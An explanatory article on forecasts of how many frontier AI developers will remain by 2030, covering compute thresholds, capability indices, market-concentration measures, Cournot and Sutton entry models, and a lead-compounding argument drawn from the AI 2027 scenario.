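# Forecasts of consolidation among frontier AI developers

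## What the AI frontier is and which developers are on it

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or close to the highest capability reached so far. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). People in the field also call frontier developers "labs".

Building such a model starts with pretraining, in which the developer uses thousands of specialised chips to train a very large neural network on trillions of tokens (fragments of words) until it predicts the next token well. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model using human ratings and tasks a computer can mark, such as writing code, so that it follows instructions and reasons through problems. The developer then tests the model, sells access to it, and starts on the next one, because a lead seldom lasts. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year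 after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

Forecasters disagree about how many organisations will still be developing frontier AI in 2030. Some expect three to five, some expect one, and some expect the field to stay crowded. Part of the disagreement is about which organisations to count, because the number of frontier developers today ranges from three to about twenty depending on the definition.

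### How many there are depends on the yardstick

Laws tend to define the frontier by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's frontier AI law of 2025 starts at 10^26. The large American developers rarely publish their figures. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, a rule of thumb gives an estimate:

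$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is compute, $N$ is the number of parameters active for each token, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The parameter counts in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* show how many training tokens each model needs to cross the European line. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, has 104 billion active parameters and would cross at 16 trillion tokens. Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 would cross at about 18 trillion, Tencent's Hy4 at 33 trillion and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at 42 trillion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with only 16 billion active parameters, would need 104 trillion.

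DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba reported training sets of roughly 15 to 36 trillion tokens for models of 2024 and 2025. If 2026 models used at least as much, Moonshot and Alibaba are very likely over 10^25 FLOP, Tencent is probably over, and Z.ai is borderline. The five big American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) are presumably all over too, which brings the total to at least seven and perhaps a dozen. Moonshot would have to train Kimi on 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, so at that threshold the list probably shrinks to the American developers. These estimates are low because the formula covers only pretraining. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time, because more developers cross it every year while the best models move further above it.

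Most people who talk about the frontier define it by capability, so counting the developers on it requires a scale and a cut-off. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests on models, publishes an Intelligence Index. The version described in its *Comparison of Models* draws on nine evaluations, which cover areas including office work, coding, scientific research and factual reliability. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index in November 2026 with 65 points. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, put Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 61, one point behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. With a cut-off of five points below the top score, the three frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

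The same cut-off gave a different three developers in September, when Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic and OpenAI at 53 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 48. Google's best-performing model ranked tenth, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), and industry insiders were asking whether the company could catch up. By November Google had taken the lead and lost it, although no developer had entered or left the industry in between. A snapshot of capability is therefore a poor way to detect consolidation. A better way is to count every developer that came within the cut-off at some point in the last half-year. That gives five if we count xAI for Grok 4.6, which Artificial Analysis scored five points behind the leader on 1 September.

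Some forecasters prefer to state a developer's distance from the leader as a lag, the time it takes to match what the leader has already shown. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, can be converted into lags. By Epoch AI's figures, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point is worth about 26 days and a gap of seven points is half a year. But the 90% confidence interval around a single model's score can be wide. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it ran from 142.6 to 147.3, which is four months of progress at that rate. The index is therefore not precise enough to establish that a developer is within three months of the leader.

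Ranking developers by usage gives a different list. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among hundreds of models, all came from Chinese developers: Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) pointed out that most corporate work does not need the smartest model. About a dozen suppliers had a noticeable share of OpenRouter's traffic that month, and the largest had 19%.

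OpenRouter's data leaves out people who use ChatGPT in a browser and companies that buy directly from a developer. Tokens are also a poor measure of revenue. Artificial Analysis gives a blended price of $7.70 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra and $0.18 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so DeepSeek has to sell more than forty tokens to take in what OpenAI gets for one. DeepSeek also earns nothing when other companies host its open model, because they keep what they charge. Revenue would better indicate who can afford the next training run, but Google and Meta fold their models into search, advertising and cloud services, so no clean count of revenue by developer exists.

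### The developers in late 2026

The table lists the main developers with a recent model and its score. Scores are comparable only within one scale. Artificial Analysis often revises its index. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on 1 September and 53 after a revision later that month, although the model had not changed. The Chinese developers' scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which has different units.

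| Developer | Owner or main backers | Country | Recent model | Score | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stock-market listing in November 2026; Amazon and Google hold stakes | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | Intelligence Index, November |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, SoftBank | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | Intelligence Index, November |
| Google | Alphabet | United States | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | Intelligence Index, November |
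| Meta | Meta Platforms | United States | Muse Wonder | 48 (Muse Spark 1.3) | Intelligence Index v4.3, September; leader at 53 |
| xAI | SpaceX | United States | Grok 4.6 | 61 | Intelligence Index, 1 September; leader at 66 |
| Mistral | Independent; ASML is a major shareholder | France | Mistral Small 4 | – | – |
| Moonshot AI | Alibaba and Tencent among investors | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 341 | Progress Index |
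| Tencent | Listed company | China | Hy4 | 327 | Progress Index |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, a hedge fund | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 324 | Progress Index |
| Z.ai | Listed company | China | GLM-5.3 | 323 | Progress Index |
| Xiaomi | Listed company | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 321 | Progress Index |
| Alibaba | Listed company | China | Qwen4 Max | 320 (Qwen3.8-Flash-Next) | Progress Index |
| MiniMax | Listed company | China | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 318 | Progress Index |

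Mistral is the leading European developer, but none of its models is among the top models on any of these rankings, though Artificial Analysis lists Mistral Small 4 for its speed. Under a strict definition of the frontier, neither Mistral nor any Chinese developer is on it. Zvi noted in November that there was still no open model in Fable's class.

Some very rich companies narrowly miss inclusion in the table. Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model, on 1 December, and Microsoft introduced seven models of its own in June. Apple instead agreed in January to base its future models on Google's Gemini. Shivam's *AI in 2026* describes all three moves as part of a year in which technology companies pushed into each other's businesses. The moves matter for a forecast about 2030 because Amazon and Microsoft could plausibly join the frontier, and most forecasts of consolidation include only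 developers leaving it.

### What counts as consolidation

Consolidation here means a fall in the number of independent frontier developers. The simplest route is exit, when a developer stops trying to train frontier models, though the company may continue by selling applications or hosting other developers' models. A merger turns two developers into one. A large firm can also absorb a start-up through a licence-and-hire deal, licensing its technology and hiring its leading staff without buying the company, as Microsoft did with Inflection AI in 2024. Because the start-up still legally exists afterwards, a count of registered companies will miss the loss.

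Many large acquisitions don't change the number of frontier developers. SpaceX's takeover of xAI gave one frontier developer a new owner. Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion would combine a chip designer with a platform for sharing models, neither of which is a frontier developer as defined here.

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms:

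$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

With shares in per cent, a monopoly scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the firms' squared market shares. Five equal firms have 20% each and score 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two of them merge, the shares become 40, 20, 20 and 20, and the index rises to 1,600 + 3 × 400 = 2,800. If instead one of the five exits and its customers spread evenly over the rest, the four remaining firms have 25% each and score 2,500. Both events reduce the number of developers from five to four, but the index is higher after the merger because the shares are less equal.

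Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.6 after the merger and 4 after the exit. American competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated; the threshold was 2,500 between 2010 and 2023. Five equal-sized firms score 2,000, and unequal shares raise the score, so any market with five or fewer firms is above 1,800. A forecast of three to five frontier developers therefore implies a highly concentrated market, provided that smaller developers have a negligible share.

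### The supply-chain figures, and why counting models misleads

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the whole AI supply chain and concluded that the public worries about the wrong layer. Frontier models, measured by developer, scored about 490 in 2025, equivalent to about twenty firms of equal size. Usage on OpenRouter scored 1,149 in July 2026, and cloud computing scored 1,410. Scores were much higher in the chip supply chain. High-bandwidth memory, which three firms make, scored 4,174. Advanced chip packaging, about 90% of which is done by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, scored 8,100. The most advanced lithography machines, on which ASML has a monopoly, scored the maximum of 10,000. These bottlenecks mean that nominal rivals depend on the same few suppliers, but we can't infer from them how many developers there will be.

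The same models look highly concentrated when grouped by the developer's country. Akimitsu's country index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, as the United States and China pulled away from other countries. The upward trend is believable, but the 2026 figure is uncertain. Akimitsu marks it as provisional, and it covers only 23 models, released up to July. The only split of 23 models among countries that gives 5,539 is sixteen, six and one, and moving one model from the largest group to the next would lower the index to about 5,200. A developer's nationality can also be debatable. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google DeepMind, the London-based lab behind Gemini, under the United Kingdom. The figure for 2025, the last complete year, is more reliable. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in that year's sample and American ones 68, which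 gives an index a little over 4,000, still more than twice the agencies' threshold.

The developer figure of 490 has a deeper problem because it comes from counting releases. A small, cheap model counts as much as Claude Fable 5.2, and a developer gains share by releasing models often. In the summer of 2026, Google released four models in its fast, inexpensive Flash line in 106 days, but not the flagship it had promised for June. A release count would have made Google look very productive when its best model ranked tenth. China's lead in releases in 2025 is also a poor sign of who was ahead, since every developer within five points of the top in September and November 2026 was American.

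A sample with 164 "frontier" models in one year is also based on a loose definition of the word. If the five developers that came within reach of the lead in the second half of 2026 had equal shares, the index would be 2,000. With only the three at the top in November, it would be 3,333. Equal shares are a simplification, and Akimitsu repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's caution that a high index would not by itself prove market power. But whether frontier AI looks competitive or like a tight oligopoly depends mostly on which developers the sample includes.

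## The forecast that three to five developers will share the frontier

The best-known forecast that a few developers will share the frontier comes from Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said he did not expect AI to become a monopoly. He expects it to end up with as many players as cloud computing, which by his count has "three, maybe four".

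### Amodei's comparison with cloud computing

In Amodei's account, monopolies usually come from network effects. Each new user makes a service like Facebook more useful to everyone already on it, so the biggest service extends its lead. High entry costs tend to leave a handful of firms instead. A cloud company needs both a huge amount of capital and people who know how to run a cloud. Amodei imagined an investor offering $100 billion to a newcomer. The investor would be betting that the newcomer could do everything the established firms have learned to do. Even if it could, the extra competition would shrink the profits that made the market attractive.

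He expects those profits to be moderate, with margins that are "not astronomical" but "not zero". He also thinks AI developers have an advantage over cloud companies because their products differ more from one another. Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different kinds of coding and have different styles. He made the same point in 2025 when he jokingly asked John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, whether sitting in a room with ten people whose brains are much like his meant he had been commoditised.

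In 2025, Amodei gave Collison a wider range, "between three and six players, depending on how you count", and thought the final set of players was probably almost complete. He was counting existing companies that could build frontier models and had enough capital to keep going. The number he gave Patel in 2026 was for a mature industry, so he hadn't necessarily lowered his forecast.

Patel objected that there were already three leading firms and none was making a profit. Amodei replied that each model can be profitable even while the company as a whole reports a loss. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, which leaves $2 billion. Meanwhile, the company is spending $10 billion on the next model, so it reports a loss until training budgets level off. For that stage he imagined a developer that buys $100 billion of computing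 a year, uses half for training and half to serve customers who pay $150 billion, and keeps $50 billion. He stressed that all these numbers were stylised. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* has since offered some support, reporting that Anthropic made an operating profit in each of the first two quarters of 2026.

Amodei has an obvious interest in this forecast. He and Anthropic's six other founders started with equal stakes, and Anthropic shares would be worth buying if a few developers survived with healthy margins. He would also find it awkward to predict a monopoly, a word he told Patel his lawyers never want him to say.

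### What investors and research firms expect

In *AI Market Clarity*, the start-up investor Elad Gil named seven core developers of language models: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Writing before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, he thought three or four of them were already clear winners on benchmarks and with customers. Because competing now took many billions of dollars, he expected few new developers to emerge unless someone made a breakthrough that somehow didn't spread. He thought newer labs such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines might find a new approach, raise enough money or be bought by a larger company.

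Gil's "three or four" describes the market in 2025. He claimed to see the likely leaders only for the next year or two, and he left Chinese developers for another essay. He also expected mergers to reduce AI markets in general to "one or a small handful", which allows for a single winner. His claim about entry has held up so far. Five of his seven developers came within five points of the top score in the second half of 2026, and no newcomer did.

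The investments Gil lists are mostly in companies that build on other developers' models, such as Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. Those companies benefit when several suppliers compete for their business. Investors who own shares in the developers have a different reason to hope for several winners. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reported in April that many in the industry are betting on more than one. In a fuller retelling by Newsbeast, a Greek news site, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, who does best if both survive, said that total dominance by one company would be the biggest worry. Sequoia, another venture capital firm with AI investments, was already talking about "five finalists" in 2024.

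Research firms and brokers have been less willing to name a number of frontier developers, and their numbers are easy to misread:

- Gartner's *Innovation Guide for Generative AI Model Providers* (2025) called the market highly concentrated, with a few providers, because of the data, computing and engineering that models require. Gartner sells this kind of advice to companies choosing suppliers.
- Gartner also expects 75% fewer players by 2029, according to Pangeanic, a language-technology vendor that uses the forecast to argue that most companies shouldn't build large models. But the forecast covers the whole generative AI industry, including software and hosting companies. Applying it to five frontier developers would leave roughly one, and Gartner's reasoning gives no support for that.
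- PitchBook, a data company owned by Morningstar, profiled a "Frontier Five" in Rolfes (2026), *Ranking the AI Giants*. The five are Databricks, Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence. This is a ranking of private companies, which is why Google and Meta are missing.
- The brokerage Bernstein, whose clients trade on its research, forecast market shares. *AI Market Split* (2026) reported its view that Chinese companies could take 35–40% of the global market, without saying how many companies would divide it.

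The figure of three to five rests mainly on Amodei's analogy and Gil's observation of which developers were ahead. The economics behind both is more useful for assessing the forecast than the number of people who agree with it.

### How many developers the market has room for

Amodei told Patel that he had a Cournot equilibrium in mind. In this model, which the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price then settles at the level where customers buy the total. Suppose the price is $a - bQ$, where $Q$ is total output, and each unit costs $c$ to produce. A firm keeps expanding until the margin on one more unit equals what it loses by pushing down the price of the $q$ units it already sells:

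$$a - bQ - c = bq$$

With $n$ identical firms, $Q = nq$, so each produces

$$q = \frac{a-c}{b(n+1)}$$

Its margin per unit is $(a-c)/(n+1)$. Multiplying the margin by the quantity and subtracting the fixed cost $F$ gives each firm's profit:

$$\pi = \frac{K}{(n+1)^2} - F, \qquad K = \frac{(a-c)^2}{b}$$

$F$ is the cost of training a competitive model, and $K$ is the size of the market. $K$ doubles when the number of customers doubles, but it isn't the same as revenue. A monopolist would earn $K/4$ before paying $F$.

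New firms enter as long as they can cover $F$, which means until

$$n + 1 = \sqrt{K/F}$$

If the result isn't a whole number, $n$ is rounded down.

| Market size $K$ | Fixed cost $F$ | $\sqrt{K/F}$ | Room for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16 | 5 | 4 firms |
| 400 | 64 | 2.5 | 1 firm |
| 1,600 | 64 | 5 | 4 firms |

In the first row, four firms each earn 16, which just covers their fixed costs. If a fifth entered, each firm's earnings would fall to about 11, and all five would lose about 5. The fifth firm corresponds to Amodei's $100 billion newcomer. In the second row, the one remaining firm makes a profit of 36, but a second firm has no reason to enter because each would then earn only 44, less than the fixed cost of 64.

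A forecast of three to five firms therefore implies that $K/F$ will stay between 16 and 49, which is a narrow range when both quantities are growing so fast. Suppose the market can support four firms today, with $K/F$ at 25, and that it triples every year while training costs quadruple. After four years the ratio is about 8, and the market can support only one firm. If the market quadruples every year and training costs triple, the ratio after four years is about 79, and the market can support seven.

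In the example Amodei gave Collison, revenue and training cost both rise tenfold with each model, so the number of firms stays constant. Real figures for $K$ are poor. Gartner (2026) expects spending on foundation models to double from $11.4 billion in 2025 to $23.4 billion in 2026. But according to Axios, Anthropic alone had reached $30 billion in annualised revenue by about the end of April, so Gartner must be counting something much narrower than developers' revenue. If the market only doubled in a year while training costs rose tenfold, a market with room for four firms would have room for only one by the end of that year.

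In Amodei's own stylised example, a mature developer earns $100 billion after paying for the computing that serves customers, and spends $50 billion on training, so it earns twice its fixed cost. If three identical firms did that, $K/F$ would be 32, which leaves room for a fourth firm but not a fifth. If four firms did it, $K/F$ would be 50, which leaves room for six in total. Margins that high should attract newcomers, so something besides the cost of training has to keep them out.

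Amodei's answer is know-how, the collective skill of building a very complicated system. He told Collison that this is harder to leak than simple ideas, which get out quickly or which other labs find independently. Patel doubted this because few technologies spread as fast as improvements in AI algorithms, and because AI research depends heavily on raw intelligence, which capable AI models would make abundant. Amodei conceded that if models can build models, the ability to make them could spread throughout the economy, but he thought this would commoditise everything at once and would come long after the systems he expects in the next few years.

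### When developers compete on quality

So far $F$ has been a given, like the price of a factory. But AI developers choose how much to spend on training, and they spend more to get ahead of each other. The economist John Sutton developed a theory of this kind of competition in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). He called a sunk cost exogenous when technology determines it, and endogenous when firms choose it to make customers prefer their product, as with advertising and research.

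Sutton compared food and drink industries across six countries. When advertising mattered little, as in flour, a larger market could support a more fragmented industry. But industries in which firms competed through brands, such as breakfast cereals, stayed concentrated even in the largest countries, because the extra customers made advertising more worthwhile. The leading firms spent more on it, and a newcomer had to match them.

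A simple version of his model shows why. Customers spend a fixed total $S$ and pick whichever product offers the most quality for the money. With $n$ identical firms, each earns $S/n^2$ before fixed costs. Now suppose that raising quality by 1% raises the fixed cost by $\beta$%. A firm that gets 1% ahead of its rivals increases its earnings by about $2(n-1)^2/n$ per cent. Firms stop spending when a further improvement would no longer pay for itself, and newcomers stop arriving when earnings just cover the fixed cost. Putting these conditions together gives

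$$\frac{2(n-1)^2}{n} = \beta$$

The number of firms does not depend on the size of the market, $S$. If $S$ doubles, each firm earns twice as much and spends twice as much on quality. Sutton's theory gives a reason to expect $K$ and $F$ to quadruple together, which looked like a coincidence in the earlier table. That makes the theory the best argument for a stable small group of developers.

But the number of firms depends on $\beta$. A value of about 2.7 gives three firms, 4.5 gives four and 6.4 gives five. $\beta$ is low when quality is cheap to improve. Firms then compete harder on quality, and fewer can afford to stay in the market.

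Quality here means what customers will pay, which makes $\beta$ hard to measure for AI, and Amodei's remarks imply different values. He told Collison that when Anthropic spends ten times as much on a model, a pharmaceutical company will often value the result at about ten times as much. Taken literally, that makes $\beta$ equal to 1, and the formula gives two firms. He told Patel that returns to training are logarithmic, so that after the first $50 billion a year an extra $20 billion adds little. That implies a much higher $\beta$ and more firms. Both were offhand comments, and the model is very simple. Still, anyone who uses sunk costs to argue for three or four developers needs a better estimate of how much more customers will pay for a better model than these comments provide.

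Sutton's theory also sets a minimum level of concentration but no maximum. It explains why a growing market might never become crowded. It is therefore better evidence against a crowded frontier than against a monopoly.

The mechanism stops working once customers no longer pay for improvements. Bernstein expects this to happen for many uses, because customers will choose by price and availability when a model is good enough for the task. The cost of making an adequate model is then fixed, like the price of a factory, so a bigger market can support more firms. Bernstein's two-tier market, with expensive frontier models for difficult work and cheap models for the rest, would fit a few developers at the frontier and many below it.

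### Whether AI is enough like cloud computing

Cournot's firms earn a margin because they compete on quantity. If firms with identical products compete on price instead, each can win the whole market by charging slightly less, and two firms are enough to push the price down to the cost of production. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox. Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that selling access to AI models comes unusually close to this case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have similar costs and produce models that perform similarly, and customers can switch between them with very little effort.

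They support this with the history of railways, electricity, telecoms and airlines, where the companies that built the infrastructure rarely kept much of the value it created. Airlines typically have net margins of 2–4%. At a 5% margin, AI companies would need $16–32 trillion in annual revenue to recover an investment of $4–8 trillion over five years, and the upper figure is about a quarter of world GDP.

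A market with thin margins may have few developers. If the price of using a model falls to the cost of running it, nobody earns back the cost of training it, and a second company that foresaw this wouldn't train one. Sutton argued more generally that tougher price competition leaves room for fewer firms. Complete commoditisation combined with expensive training would therefore lead either to one developer or to several that lose money for as long as someone funds them. Narayanan and Kapur themselves expect the frontier to stay competitive, with developers earning their profits from products built on top of the models, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code.

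Many commentators agree with only part of Amodei's view. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI labs have no ‘moat’ except access to capital*, reported that the technology analyst Benedict Evans agrees that money keeps newcomers out but thinks the models are becoming commodities. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, likewise treats capital barriers and commoditisation as separate questions. *The Warring States Period*, a 2026 essay for investors, counts five credible American developers in a market that people had recently seen as a duopoly, and predicts pressure on margins. As a rough illustration, going from two firms to five in Cournot's model halves the margin per unit.

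Amodei's choice of a quantity model is defensible. Developers have to reserve data centres a year or two ahead, as he told Patel, and then serve whatever demand there is. The economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms which commit to capacity first and set prices afterwards can earn the margins that Cournot's quantity model predicts. A developer with no spare chips gains little by undercutting a rival, because it couldn't serve the rival's customers. This depends on computing power staying scarce, and Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to be temporary.

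Cloud computing is a weaker precedent because its customers find it harder to switch providers than AI customers do. Collison recalled that pundits dismissed cloud as a commodity until 2015, when Amazon published results showing that its cloud business was extremely profitable. Narayanan and Kapur attribute profits like these to lock-in. Cloud providers charge for moving data out, tie customers to services that only they run, and sign them to spending commitments. Axios reports that IT departments are avoiding long AI commitments so that they can change models, and Morningstar describes switching between models on third-party platforms as nearly frictionless.

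Customers who can switch easily may still not see the models as interchangeable. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users protested until the company brought it back, an episode Narayanan and Kapur themselves cite. Personal attachment is probably less important to a company running millions of automated requests, though, and Narayanan and Kapur expect business customers to provide most of the revenue. Developers are trying to make switching harder with products that store a company's documents and learn its working habits. If they succeed, the AI market will look more like cloud computing, and Amodei's forecast of moderate profits for a few firms will be more plausible.

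The market could also end up more concentrated than the forecast predicts. Morningstar sees an early network effect in AI, because usage generates data that improves the models, which attracts more usage. By Amodei's own reasoning, strong network effects lead to monopoly. Narayanan and Kapur don't see strong effects of this kind yet, partly because business customers have been reluctant to let developers train on their data.

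The number of cloud companies depends on which providers are counted. TechRadar's *Gartner analysts assess the future of cloud infrastructure* named six large providers, including Alibaba, IBM and Oracle, as examples of a group that held more than 90% of the market in 2019. Amodei's "three, maybe four" presumably refers to the leaders, so his analogy allows for several smaller AI developers surviving behind the largest ones.

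The entry formula also assumes that every firm must cover its costs from its AI business. Google and Meta can fund models from advertising, and Gil pointed out that cloud companies have a reason to finance developers even when the investment itself is poor, because developers and their customers buy cloud services. If $K$ is 400 and $F$ is 64, the market can support only one firm. If cloud companies cover 48 of the 64 for every developer, each developer needs to earn only 16, and the market can support four. But if only one developer has such a backer, an independent rival would earn 44 against a cost of 64 and would have to leave, even if its model was just as good.

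## The forecast that one developer will be left

The frontier could shrink to one developer in three ways. Training could become so expensive that the market has room for only one firm. One developer could automate AI research first and get so far ahead that its rivals give up. Or the developers could merge, by agreement or because a government makes them. The people who have worked out these arguments in most detail usually conclude that a few labs would remain, or one project in the United States and another in China, rather than one developer for the whole world.

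### Training costs and natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more firms could. Suppose it costs $F$ to develop a model and $c$ to serve each unit of demand. One firm can supply quantity $Q$ for $F + cQ$, while $n$ firms would spend $nF + cQ$ because each must develop its own model. By this definition, frontier AI is already a natural monopoly, and so is most software.

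But wasteful competition can last a long time. In the Cournot example with a market size $K$ of 400 and a training cost $F$ of 16, four firms can stay in business, although together they spend 64 on training where one firm would spend 16. Training costs alone reduce the market to a single developer only if $K/F$ falls below 9.

Trevor Chow argues in *The Intelligence Consolidation* that scaling laws, the patterns by which models improve with more computing power, favour concentrating that power in few hands. He estimates that GPT-4 cost about $63 million to train, and that sustaining the same pace of improvement until 2028 would take a training run 300 times as expensive, or about $19 billion. He also estimates that a suitable data centre costs 8 to 16 times as much as a single run, which would be $152 billion to $304 billion up front. When he was writing, the lower figure would have used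 up all of Microsoft's cash and a year of its free cash flow.

Chow compares this with chip factories, whose cost has historically doubled every four years. In the early 2000s, 26 manufacturers could make the then-current 130-nanometre chips. By 2020 only three could make 7-nanometre chips, and he now counts only TSMC at the frontier, with about 67% of the global market.

Investors seem to disagree, since many back several labs at once. Sequoia has invested in seven, including OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Chow considers whether they expect an oligopoly like the one in proprietary trading, where firms bet their own money on financial markets. Trading firms protect their methods with non-compete agreements of up to three years, and each can keep a profitable niche because any one advantage, such as being the fastest, can earn only so much money. He thinks AI has neither feature,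 because California doesn't enforce non-competes and more computing power improves a model at almost everything. The median model stayed among the five most used on OpenRouter for only three weeks. Chow concludes that the investors don't know who will win, and calls their diversification "indecisive".

That last judgement is too harsh. Suppose exactly one of five labs will survive, each has a 20% chance, and the survivor's shares will be worth ten times their purchase price. An investor who puts the same amount into each lab is certain to double their money. Putting everything into one lab has the same expected return but an 80% chance of losing it all. So backing several labs makes sense even for someone who expects a monopoly. Chow is right, though, that these portfolios aren't evidence that several labs will survive.

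The main objection to the cost argument is that the market is growing too. If there was room for four firms when GPT-4 came out, and training costs rise 300-fold by 2028, the market would have to grow about 108-fold to leave room for more than one. That means growing roughly 2.5-fold a year for five years, which is fast for most industries but not obviously for this one. Developers have also raised more money than Chow's comparison with Microsoft would suggest. Infobae, an Argentine news site, puts the investment associated with OpenAI's Stargate data centres at $500 billion, although that covers several sites and partners.

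Customers may also pay to keep a second supplier in business. Chow describes how Intel won 80–90% of the PC processor market within ten years of IBM choosing its design, and then kept most of it for decades. But AMD was able to make compatible processors because IBM insisted on a second source. The split between frontier and cheaper models also matters, and the think tank CNAS (2026) lists the share that "good enough" AI will capture among the main uncertainties.

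Chow expects that "only a few of the labs will make it" if scaling continues. He comes closest to predicting a monopoly in consumer chatbots. People tend to choose one search engine and stay with it, and he thinks they could do the same with a chatbot that was obviously better on first try. Even then, other frontier developers could survive by selling to businesses.

### A lead that compounds

A developer could also win by getting AI to do its research. This argument has five steps, each with its own assumption:

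1. One developer builds AI that can do most of the work of AI research, and does so before its rivals. This assumes that such work can be automated with something like today's methods.
2. The AI speeds up research. For this, the extra labour has to help even though the developer has only so much computing power for experiments.
3. Each improvement brings the next one sooner. That happens only if AI gets better at finding new ideas faster than new ideas get harder to find.
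4. Rivals can't catch up by copying, hiring or stealing. The developer has to keep its methods and its models secret.
5. The developer uses its advantage to drive rivals out, for instance by buying the chips they need. Chip makers, customers and governments have to let it.

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) work through a version of this forecast in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals start three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can help with AI research and keeps its best models to itself. Kokotajlo and colleagues express the resulting speedup as a progress multiplier, where 1.5 means that a week of research with AI produces as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and, in 2027, reaches 3 in January, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August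 and 50 in September.

To see what this does to a lead, suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as OpenBrain with a lag of $\tau$. If $m(s)$ is the multiplier at time $s$, the rival's deficit at time $t$, measured in ordinary research time, is

$$\text{gap}(t) = \int_{t-\tau}^{t} m(s)\,ds$$

If the multiplier stays at 1.5, a rival six months behind has a deficit of nine months of research. At the start of July 2027, a rival with the same lag is missing two months at a multiplier of 3, three months at 4 and one month at 10, for a total of 28 months of research. By the start of September, the same lag equals 57 months of research, or nearly five years.

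Recursive self-improvement increases how much the leader can do before a rival catches up, but it doesn't by itself increase the time the rival needs. In *AI 2027*, the trailing American companies release models in July that approach what OpenBrain had in January, so they are still only six months behind. The lag gets longer only if the rival also progresses more slowly than the leader did at the same level of capability, for example because it has fewer chips.

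Computing power is the best-known obstacle to such rapid progress, and Kokotajlo and colleagues allow for it. In their scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder in March 2027, each working at 30 times human speed, but algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI. Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, adds in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the researchers they surveyed mostly expected AI help to make their work "somewhat faster" even with no extra computing power. He argues that these small gains compound. The survey supports the second step of the argument better than the third, because a moderate speed-up can run into diminishing returns before it compounds.

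Diminishing returns would also let rivals catch up. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a field with five to ten years of ordinary progress left. With a multiplier of 100, the leader would make all of that progress in 18 to 37 days. A rival three months behind with the same multiplier would reach the same limit three months later, ending the leader's advantage. To stay ahead permanently, the leader would have to keep finding new approaches.

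The need for secrecy fits poorly with Chow's case for consolidation, in which secrets hardly matter because they get out so quickly. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model in February 2027, and in August the leading Chinese project, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

The last step is the hardest to defend, because even in *AI 2027* competition alone doesn't leave OpenBrain as the only American developer. In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain slows down to make its AI safer, and the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of the five trailing American companies. The government sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. DeepCent has a fifth as much computing power as OpenBrain but isn't far behind, with a multiplier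 of 150 to OpenBrain's 200. In the other ending, OpenBrain keeps racing and DeepCent survives until 2029, when the United States and China agree to replace both companies' AIs with a jointly designed successor.

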